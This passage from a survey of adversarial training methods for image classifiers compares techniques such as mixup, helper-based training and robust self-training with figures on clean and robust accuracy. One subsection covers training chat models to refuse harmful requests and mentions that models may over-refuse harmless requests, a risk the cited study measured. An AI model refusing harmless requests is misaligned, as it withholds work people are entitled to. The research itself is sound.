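Logit margins could also explain this result. A change of 0.6 in the gap between two logits can flip the prediction for an image with a logit margin of 0.5, while an image with a margin of 4 keeps its prediction even after a change of 2. Kanai and colleagues found that hard training images have logit margins near zero under PGD-AT. The attack may therefore succeed on such images with a small change because they start close to the boundary, whether or not the model has over-learned them.

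The proposed remedy does not follow closely from the diagnosis either. *Robust Alignment* defines its goal as a representation $h$ that changes in proportion to the perturbation:

$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big),\qquad 0\le\mu\le1$$

A network whose representation doesn't change at all satisfies this equation, since both sides are then zero. The definition requires any change to follow a straight line, but doesn't set how large it must be. DICAR can even discourage change when $s$ is close to 1, because the blend is then almost entirely one view and the penalty pushes the perturbed prediction to match the clean one, much as TRADES does.

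Wang, Ye and colleagues also proved that DICAR acts on the model's derivatives. Their formula contains only second and higher derivatives, so it penalises curvature but not slope. They also assume that the perturbation budget approaches zero, and at zero there is no attack. DICAR may still be a useful regulariser, but neither the proof nor the experiment establishes that misalignment causes the trade-off.

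### Examples for accuracy and examples for robustness

A study with larger groups gives firmer support for treating hard images gently. In 2023, Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10 training images by a running average of the true class's probability on the perturbed image:

$$c^t=\alpha\,c^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_y(\tilde x)$$

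A low value means the model has performed poorly on the image throughout training. They compared the 30% of images with the lowest values and the 30% with the highest. From epoch 50 of TRADES training, they changed the weight on either the clean loss or the KL penalty for one group and kept the usual weights, 1 and 6, for all other images.

Raising the clean loss weight from 1 to 1.5 on the hard images increased clean accuracy significantly, but robust accuracy then declined late in training. The same change on the easy images had little effect. Reducing the penalty on the hard images raised clean accuracy more, and lowered robustness less, than reducing it on the easy ones. Increasing the penalty gave a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy when applied to the easy images. Ge and colleagues therefore call the hard images "accuracy-crucial" and the easy ones "robustness-crucial".

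This supports the same practical conclusion as RAAT's boundary experiment, but the two groups of examples differ. The hard 30% can include images that the model misclassifies even without a perturbation, which RAAT's definition of a boundary example excludes.

Ge and colleagues applied the finding by ranking images from hardest to easiest and increasing the penalty weight with rank. If the weight runs from 1 to 15, the hardest image gets 1, the middle one 8 and the easiest 15. With TRADES, this improved the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD.

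They also applied the idea to FastAT, which trains with a single attack step, by giving hard images a smaller step. Of their tests, this is the closest to RAAT because it changes the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 76.13% to 89.22%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 38.94% to 37.27%. The adaptive steps also prevented a sudden collapse in robustness that otherwise occurs in FastAT. Both models were far less robust than good PGD-AT models, so the result may not carry over to stronger training.

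### Budgets that vary by pixel

The budget can also vary within an image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, divided CIFAR-10 images into quarters and trained with a budget of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the others. Moving the smaller budget from the bottom right to the upper left, with the total budget unchanged, raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.75% to 47.69%.

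For each image, PART chooses which pixels to perturb less. It uses a class activation map, which estimates how much each region contributes to the model's score for a class. Pixels in important regions keep the full perturbation budget of 8/255, and the others get 7/255. The first 20 of 80 epochs use ordinary adversarial training, because an untrained model cannot identify the important regions reliably. The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

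| Base method | Clean, base | Clean, with PART | AutoAttack, base | AutoAttack, with PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.58% | 83.42% | 41.63% | 41.74% |
| TRADES | 78.16% | 79.36% | 45.05% | 45.97% |
| MART | 76.82% | 78.67% | 45.10% | 45.19% |

PART raised clean accuracy by one or two points without lowering robust accuracy. It was also slightly more accurate than each base method under an adaptive attack that used the same kind of map to place larger perturbations. But the baselines are weak. The PGD-AT model was about six points less robust under AutoAttack than the ResNet-18 models Kanai and colleagues trained. In the table, PART also has a smaller average budget than its baselines, which can raise clean accuracy by itself. A baseline with a uniform budget between 7/255 and 8/255 would separate that effect from the effect of the choice of pixels.

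## Interpolated adversarial training: clean and adversarial examples in one loss

FAT, RAAT and PART try to protect clean accuracy by weakening the training perturbations. Another approach keeps the full attack and trains on clean images alongside the perturbed ones. A method can use the clean images in the loss as they are or blend them with each other first.

### A weighted sum of two losses

The simplest mixture is older than PGD-AT. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses:

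$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\ell(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\tilde x,y)$$

They set α to 0.5, their first guess, and did not tune it. They found $\tilde x$ with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every colour value by the full budget in a single step.

In the running example, the clean loss is 0.357 and the loss on the perturbed image is 0.916, so the half-and-half loss is 0.637. If an update again changes both predictions to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the PGD-AT loss falls from 0.916 to 0.693, but the half-and-half loss rises from 0.637 to 0.693. The update lowers the mixed loss only if the clean weight α is below about 0.4. This weight therefore controls the trade-off much as β does in TRADES, although the mixed loss compares each prediction only with the label, not with the other prediction.

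On MNIST, this mixture reduced the clean error of a network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had a clean error of 1.14% with ordinary training and 0.78% with the mixture, averaged over five runs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.25, the error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. The gain in clean accuracy fits the later finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training can act as useful data augmentation when there are few training images.

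Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the idea to ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave each of those a weight of 0.3:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}\ell(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{adv}}\ell(\tilde x_i,y_i)\Big)$$

Here $m$ = 32, $k$ = 16 and λ = 0.3. The adversarial images carry 4.8 of the total weight of 20.8, or 23%, so clean images dominate the loss.

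Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. But when Kurakin and colleagues ran the same kind of attack in many small steps, the trained network classified only 3.0% of the images correctly, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. It had kept its clean accuracy but had not become robust to anything stronger than the training attack. They also trained on multi-step examples, but this brought no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

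They found another problem with one-step attacks that use the true label. A network trained and tested on FGSM examples classified the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones, because a single step changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label.

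### Why PGD-AT leaves out clean images

Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images because they wanted to guarantee that no allowed attack could fool the network, which holds if the loss is small at every point within the budget. The gradient step for that goal uses only the worst perturbed version of each image. They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD. They therefore recommended training a network with enough capacity against the strongest possible attack.

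The min-max loss also limits the loss on clean images. An attacker may choose to leave the image unmodified, so the highest loss within the budget is at least as large as the clean loss. If training brought the highest loss close to zero, the clean loss would also be close to zero, and a separate clean term would be redundant. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT never gets near that point on test images, so a clean term can change which errors the network makes.

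Adding the clean term to PGD training does not seem to change much on its own. The adversarial training baseline in *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) averages the loss on clean images and the loss on images attacked with seven-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, it reached 87.7% clean accuracy and 45.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues. The networks differed slightly in depth, so the comparison is rough.

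### Mixup

Lamb and colleagues obtained a much larger effect by blending the images. Mixup, a form of data augmentation, overlays two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same ratio. If λ is the share of the first image, the blended image and its loss are

$$x_{\text{mix}}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \ell_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\ell(x_{\text{mix}},y_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(x_{\text{mix}},y_j)$$

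The share λ is drawn at random for each update. With λ = 0.6, colour values of 120 and 200 blend to 152. If the first image belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2, and the model gives the blend the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the loss is 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.782. The lowest possible loss is 0.673, which the model reaches by predicting (0.6, 0.4, 0). A confident prediction of (0.99, 0.01, 0) gives a loss of 1.85, so mixup discourages overconfident predictions on blends of training images.

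A variant called manifold mixup blends the values inside the network, at a layer chosen at random for each update. Neither version alone makes a network robust. In Lamb and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary mixup raised clean accuracy from 95.6% to 96.8%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD was still below 1%.

### How interpolated adversarial training works

Interpolated adversarial training, or IAT, applies mixup to clean and adversarial images separately. Each update has four steps:

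1. Blend pairs of clean images and compute the mixup loss, $\mathcal L_c$.
2. Attack the original, unblended images with PGD.
3. Blend pairs of the attacked images and compute their mixup loss, $\mathcal L_a$, using the original labels in the same proportions as the images.
4. Average the two losses and update the network with the result, $\mathcal L=(\mathcal L_c+\mathcal L_a)/2$.

Suppose the model predicts (0.35, 0.5, 0.15) for a blend of the attacked versions of the two images above. The mixup loss on this blend is 0.6 × 1.050 + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.907. The IAT loss is the average of this and the clean blend's loss of 0.782, which is 0.845. IAT never blends a clean image with an attacked one. RAAT's later penalty also blends attacked inputs, but it uses two views of the same image.

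IAT attacks the images before blending them, so part of the perturbation can cancel out. If the attack raises a colour value by 8 in one image and lowers the corresponding value by 8 in the other, the changes cancel in an equal blend. If all changes are +8 or −8, their signs are unrelated between the two images, and λ is uniformly distributed, the change in the blend averages 6 in size. IAT therefore trains on somewhat weaker perturbations than PGD-AT, and this effect is separate from any benefit of the blending itself.

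### Clean and robust accuracy of IAT

Lamb and colleagues trained wide residual networks with a budget of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% / 0.0% | 96.9% / 1.4% |
| Adversarial, with clean images | 87.7% / 45.1% | 93.9% / 46.5% |
| IAT with mixup | 93.6% / 45.1% | 96.5% / 41.6% |
| IAT with manifold mixup | 93.5% / 44.8% | 96.6% / 47.2% |

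On CIFAR-10, IAT recovered about three-quarters of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, with almost no change in accuracy under PGD. The smaller ResNet-18 gained four points of clean accuracy and lost less than one point under PGD. The baseline also trains on clean images, so blending must account for the difference. The type of blending mattered on SVHN, where ordinary mixup lowered the wide network's accuracy under PGD by almost five points and manifold mixup did not lower it.

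The robust accuracies are less certain, because the advantage of IAT shrank as Lamb and colleagues used stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, IAT with mixup led the wide baseline by eight points under FGSM, by one point under seven-step PGD, and not at all under 20-step PGD. In a separate test on the ResNet-18 with a budget of 5/255, they increased the number of PGD steps from 5 to 1,000. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.2% for the baseline and from 58.7% to 54.4% for IAT with mixup. IAT with manifold mixup lost less accuracy than IAT with mixup, falling from 59.3% to 56.4%.

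The budget also affected the ranking. With 20 steps and a budget of 2/255, IAT with mixup was three points more accurate than the baseline, but at 10/255 it was almost four points less accurate (21.5% against 25.3%). Part of IAT's advantage at small budgets comes from its higher clean accuracy.

Lamb and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Direct attacks were always much more effective than perturbations transferred from another network, and with very large budgets they succeeded on every image. These checks are useful, but neither includes an attack that targets the logit margin or one that works without gradients. Mixup encourages even probabilities, and the tests of GAIRAT showed that PGD on the cross-entropy can perform poorly against a model with such predictions. The experiments show a large gain in clean accuracy, but they predate AutoAttack, so their robust accuracy is only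 an upper bound from a relatively weak test.

### Why blending might help

Lamb and colleagues gave two reasons for the higher clean accuracy. Adversarial training may need more data than ordinary training, and blending creates new training inputs from existing ones. Blending may also make the network discard more of the detail in each image, an effect they called compression.

They tested compression by freezing a trained network and fitting a small second network to its internal representations. The second network had to learn random labels for 10,000 examples, which is easier when the representations preserve more detail. It fitted 92.1% of the labels when the frozen network had ordinary training and 97.0% when it had adversarial training, but only 64.2% with manifold mixup and 71.0% with IAT using manifold mixup. These results agree with the proposed explanation but do not show that compression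 causes the higher accuracy, since mixup changes much else about a network.

They also proved that, for two classes, the adversarial mixup loss is approximately an upper bound on the usual adversarial loss with an additional perturbation. Lowering it should therefore preserve the protection of ordinary adversarial training. But the proof requires the network's scores to behave linearly around each attacked image and to have the correct sign on all the attacked training images. Its error terms are also small only when $1-\tilde\lambda$ is close to zero, where $\tilde\lambda$ is a reweighted version of the blending share. In the mixup experiments, λ was drawn from a uniform distribution, which gives $1-\tilde\lambda$ an average of one third. The approximation may therefore be poor in those experiments.

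### Adversarial vertex mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, blended each image with a perturbed version of itself. They extended the adversarial perturbation δ beyond the budget to a point called the adversarial vertex, and then trained on a random point between the clean image and the vertex:

$$x_{\text{av}}=x+\gamma\delta,\qquad \hat x=a\,x+(1-a)\,x_{\text{av}}$$

With γ = 2, a colour value of 120 that the attack raises to 128 becomes 136 at the vertex, and training uses a value between 120 and 136. The label also becomes less certain towards the vertex but still favours the true class. If the label is (1, 0, 0) at the clean image and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) at the vertex, it is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) halfway between them.

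This addresses the complaint Pang and colleagues later made about TRADES, that a model should be allowed to become less certain as an image changes. Lee and colleagues reported higher accuracy than PGD-AT both on clean images and under PGD. But softer labels also make the probabilities more even, so the gain under PGD should be treated with the same caution as IAT's.

### Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images

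Mixing clean and adversarial images in one loss complicates batch normalisation, because the two kinds of image have different statistics. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put both kinds in the same batch, so that the network learned to handle them with shared statistics. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) instead introduces AdvProp, which adds the clean and adversarial losses but gives adversarial images their own normalisation layers during training. The finished network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

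AdvProp used adversarial examples as extra training data to raise clean accuracy. It raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then one of the strongest networks on ImageNet, by 0.7 points. This suggests that some of the harm adversarial examples do to clean accuracy comes from normalising clean and adversarial inputs with the same statistics.

Separate normalisation does not necessarily remove the trade-off, because the user has to choose one set of layers. In AR-AT, the layers for clean images gave higher clean accuracy but left almost no robustness. A network cannot simply use the clean layers for clean images and the others for attacked ones, because attacked images are not labelled as such.

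### Helper-based training: limiting the margin

Mixing in clean images does not train a network on what to predict beyond the perturbation budget. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argued that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary too far from the training images in some directions. The margin, as in MMA, is the distance from an image to the boundary, and robustness at 8/255 requires a margin of 8/255. A larger margin protects against attacks outside the budget, but the boundary may then misclassify clean images of another class.

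Helper-based adversarial training, or HAT, counters this by adding examples with perturbations twice as large as those found by the attack. As *HALO* (2025) writes it, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{HAT}}=\ell(x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,\ell(x+2\delta,\tilde y),\qquad \tilde y=\arg\max_k\,p^{\text{std}}_k(x+\delta)$$

The first two terms are the TRADES loss. The third uses the helper example, $x+2\delta$, and a label from $p^{\text{std}}$, the prediction of a network trained only on clean images. That network is easy to fool, so it will often mislabel the perturbed image, and HAT relies on these wrong labels. The TRADES penalty encourages a stable prediction up to the edge of the perturbation budget, while a wrong helper label trains the network to predict something different at twice that distance. The decision boundary should settle between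 the two.

For the running example, we can use the settings β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5 from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's *Helper-based Adversarial Training*. The first two terms come to 0.357 + 2.5 × 0.2085 = 0.878. Suppose the ordinary network assigns the perturbed image to class 2, and the model being trained gives the helper example the probabilities (0.25, 0.65, 0.10). The helper term then adds 0.5 × 0.431 = 0.215, for a total of 1.093. If the model still favoured class 1 at that distance, with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the term would add 0.602 instead. HAT thus penalises the model for remaining robust too far from the image.

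At twice the original perturbation, Lee and colleagues' adversarial vertex mixup keeps the true class as the most likely label, while HAT usually replaces it. A person would normally still consider the true class correct. A change of 16/255 is far smaller than 0.212, the distance Yang and colleagues measured between the closest training images of different CIFAR-10 classes. HAT's helper labels therefore serve to place the decision boundary rather than to describe the images. A user who cares about attacks somewhat larger than the training budget may not want that boundary.

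*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), from a second group, also reports excessive margins and attributes part of the trade-off to them. It uses a teacher model to obtain a more moderate boundary.

HAT's measured gains are real but uneven. On CIFAR-10, without additional data, a ResNet-18 reached 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy. Kanai and colleagues' TRADES model with the same type of network had 82.5% and 48.8% under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* trained both methods three times on a wide network and tested them with AutoAttack:

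| Dataset | TRADES, clean | HAT, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | HAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.86% | 86.98% | 54.31% | 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.23% | 60.42% | 29.07% | 29.42% |

HAT was slightly more robust on both datasets. Its clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 but fell by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, so this gain does not carry over reliably to problems with more classes.

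Setting γ to zero turns HAT into TRADES, which makes it simple to test the helper term by itself. A fair test uses the same β for both methods, because a lower β raises clean accuracy even without helper examples. HAT's suggested β of 2.5 is well below the usual 6 for TRADES, so if each method used its own value, some of the difference in clean accuracy would come from β rather than the helper term. Comparing the two methods over a range of β values would show whether HAT gives higher clean accuracy at the same level of robustness.

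### Ordinary conversations in language-model training

Adversarial training of language models to refuse harmful requests uses a similar mixture. These models convert text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and Zhao and colleagues describe a method for models such as BERT that perturbs the embeddings during training. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used perturbed embeddings to train chat models to refuse. In outline, one version of their loss is

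$$\mathcal L=-\ln p(r\mid x+\delta)+\ln p(h\mid x+\delta)-\ln p(a\mid u)$$

where $x+\delta$ is a harmful request with perturbed embeddings, $r$ a refusal and $h$ a harmful answer. The last term is the loss on an ordinary request $u$ with a helpful answer $a$. Without this term, a model could lower the loss by refusing everything. If an update cut the probability of each word in the helpful answer from 0.5 to 0.4, the term would rise by 0.223 per word.

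Xhonneux and colleagues reported that the models became much more resistant to attacks and largely kept their general usefulness. They also warned that standard knowledge tests can miss excessive refusal, because a model may answer multiple-choice questions correctly but refuse harmless requests in conversation. They therefore also tested the models on harmless requests worded similarly to the harmful ones.

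## Robust self-training: adding unlabelled and synthetic images

Robust self-training runs adversarial training on additional images, either unlabelled photographs or the output of a generative model, whereas mixup blends existing training images. It usually raises both clean and robust accuracy, often by several percentage points.

### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a two-class problem in which a robust classifier exists but takes many examples to find. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. Each of the $d$ values in an input follows a normal distribution with mean $y\theta_j$ and standard deviation σ, where the $\theta_j$ are typically about 1 in size and σ may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. A simple way to learn from $n$ examples is to average them, after flipping the sign of those in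 class −1:

$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ix_i,\qquad \text{prediction}=\mathrm{sgn}(\hat w\cdot x)$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but that this rule needs a number of examples that grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ for 99% robust accuracy. No other algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, expected robust accuracy is close to 50% at best, which a classifier can reach by always predicting the same class.

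Suppose $d$ = 10,000, every $\theta_j$ is 1 and σ = 5. After one example, each learned weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. On a new clean input, the noise mostly cancels. The score averages 10,000 in favour of the true class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker with ε = 0.25 shifts every value against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise raises that sum from 10,000 to about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and robust accuracy drops below 50%. Averaging four examples halves the noise. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%. With 100 times as many values per input, the rule would need roughly ten times as many examples.

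More data removes the problem here, whereas it could not help in the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues. The size of the effect depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, and found that a classifier can avoid the need for extra data by first rounding each value to the nearer of the two. MNIST resembles this case because its pixels are mostly black or white, which may be why robustness is easier to reach there. As the SVHN training set grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy.

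### Training on pseudo-labels

Labelled photographs are expensive, but the extra examples may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that robustness mainly requires stable predictions around natural images, which a model can learn without knowing their classes. An ordinary model is also accurate enough on clean images to supply the missing labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

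1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images, without any attack.
2. Use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model robustly on both sets.

If $u_j$ is an unlabelled image and $\hat y_j$ its pseudo-label, the loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}(u_j,\hat y_j)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much an unlabelled image counts relative to a labelled one. Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss for $\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}$. Its penalty does not use the label, which limits the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. In the running example, with β = 6, the cross-entropy is 0.357 and the penalty is 1.251. If the image were unlabelled and the ordinary model wrongly assigned it to class 2, the cross-entropy would rise to −ln 0.2 = 1.609, but the penalty would stay the same.

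For the two-class problem of Schmidt and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training reaches high robust accuracy with only as many labels as ordinary learning needs. The remaining examples can all be unlabelled, although the guarantee requires 72 times as many of them as the corresponding guarantee for labelled data. The pseudo-labels only have to be right clearly more often than wrong, because the average of the pseudo-labelled examples then still points in the right direction and its noise shrinks as examples are added. If only a fraction of the unlabelled data belongs to the task, the number of relevant examples needed is multiplied by one over that fraction.

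### How correct labels can raise clean error

The argument so far explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that a shortage of data can also cause clean accuracy to fall, even when every perturbed example has the correct label and a perfect robust model exists.

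The analysis uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. A common rule is to choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gives (0, 0, 1). Suppose a perturbed version of the example, (1, 1, 0), is then added, also with the correct target of 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the rule splits that total evenly, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1).

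The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies in new data. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, and the average square is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The original model was wrong only about the first weight, by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The new model is wrong by 0.5 about both weights, so its error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The perturbed example improved the first weight but worsened the second, where a mistake of the same size adds ten times as much error. If both inputs had an average square of 1, the error would have fallen to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues proved more generally that clean error cannot rise when the inputs vary equally in all directions, or when the training examples determine every weight.

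Unlabelled data help because they show how much the inputs vary. In this setting, robust self-training considers only weights that fit the labelled data and give the same prediction before and after any allowed perturbation. Among these, it chooses the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. If the change from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0) is allowed for every input, the first two weights must again sum to 1. But a deviation in the second weight now counts ten times as much, so the result is (0.91, 0.09, 1). The clean error is 0.09, far below the ordinary model's.

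Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the clean error of robust self-training is never higher than that of the ordinary model that supplies the pseudo-labels, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes that

- the true relationship is linear and the targets contain no noise;
- the ordinary model fits the labelled data exactly;
- no allowed perturbation changes the correct target;
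- the supply of unlabelled data is infinite.

A network trained on photographs meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem indicates what might happen there but doesn't guarantee it. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of labelled images rose, which is consistent with the explanation. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, but a theoretical result by Min and colleagues, cited by Raghunathan and colleagues, allows both. In that result, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then disappears.

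### Results with 500,000 unlabelled photographs

Carmon and colleagues took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in that collection don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for irrelevant images and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each CIFAR-10 class. They left out any that closely resembled a test image.

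Raghunathan and colleagues used the same 500,000 images with both PGD-AT and TRADES. The table gives a wide residual network's clean accuracy, followed by its accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Training | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% / 55.4% | 89.7% / 63.1% |

Both robust methods gained about five points of clean accuracy and at least seven points of robust accuracy. The gain for PGD-AT may be overstated, because its baseline has the same figures that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, and later training settings gave better results. The trade-off shrank but did not disappear. The highest clean accuracy of a robust model was 91.8%, which was 4.6 points below the ordinary model trained on the same images. Robust self-training beat ordinary training on clean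 images only with a smaller perturbation budget.

The pseudo-labels matter for clean accuracy. A version that used the unlabelled images only to penalise unstable predictions reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 83.2%, lower than TRADES achieved without the extra images.

Carmon and colleagues also tuned a PGD attack against their own model, which lowered its robust accuracy to 62.5%. They did not have AutoAttack, but a later comparison with stronger attacks supports the gain they reported. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites a larger network that reached 65.87% robust accuracy when trained with additional photographs and 57.14% without them.

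SVHN comes with 531,000 extra images whose true labels are known, so pseudo-labels can be compared directly with true ones. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding these images without their labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1%. The true labels would have added only another 0.4 points to each. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with 8,000 labels and the unlabelled images had higher robust accuracy than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

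### Replacing photographs with generated images

Suitable unlabelled photographs are not always available, and the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained a generative model on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and used its output as the unlabelled data. An ordinary classifier supplied the pseudo-labels, and a mixing factor α set the weight of real images against generated ones:

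$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}(x,y)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}(u,\hat y)\big]$$

A generator can help even when it has seen only the images already in the training set. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the images it produces. They used the internal features of another network to find each new image's nearest neighbour among the training images, test images and other generated images. About 90% of mixup images were closest to a training image. Of the images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, 29% were closest to a training image, 29% to a test image, and the rest to one another.

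Even very poor images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry samples. Training on 80% real images and 20% blurry ones raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Gowal and colleagues also proved that a model with unlimited capacity needs only three things from the added data: correct pseudo-labels, no samples that fool the classifier that labels them, and some chance of producing every realistic image. A real network has limited capacity, so it also matters how closely the generator matches the true distribution.

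The table compares five generators, each with a million images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Without generated images, the same network had 54.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another attack.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
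| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.15 | 60.73% |

FID does not fully predict how much a generator's images will improve robustness. StyleGAN2 had the best FID but gave less robustness than the diffusion model, perhaps because its images were slightly closer to the training set. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had also found that, of three generators, only the diffusion model stopped robust accuracy from falling late in training.

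Pseudo-labels need not be perfect here either. Robust accuracy was still 58.15% when the classifier that assigned them was only 74.47% accurate. A larger network trained with 100 million diffusion images reached 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy without any outside photographs. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 rose from 44.44% to 45.30% and clean accuracy hardly changed.

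### The share, number and quality of synthetic images

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept nearly the same training method but used a newer diffusion model, EDM. They specified the class of each image it generated, so they didn't need a classifier to supply pseudo-labels.

Each batch contained a fixed share of real images. With a million generated images, 30% real worked best for both clean and robust accuracy, while 20% worked better with five million. At 30%, an epoch of 50,000 images contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs, the network sees each real image 120 times and each generated image 14 times, so a real image has almost nine times the weight in training. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also found 30% best for models with mathematically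 proven robustness.

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of generated images without changing the length of training. The best checkpoint in the table is the one with the highest robust accuracy on validation images.

| Generated images | Clean, end of training | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
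| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the model lost nine points of robust accuracy after its best checkpoint, but with 500,000 it lost none, so early stopping became unnecessary. Adding more images brought only small gains, though longer training could make better use of them. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%.

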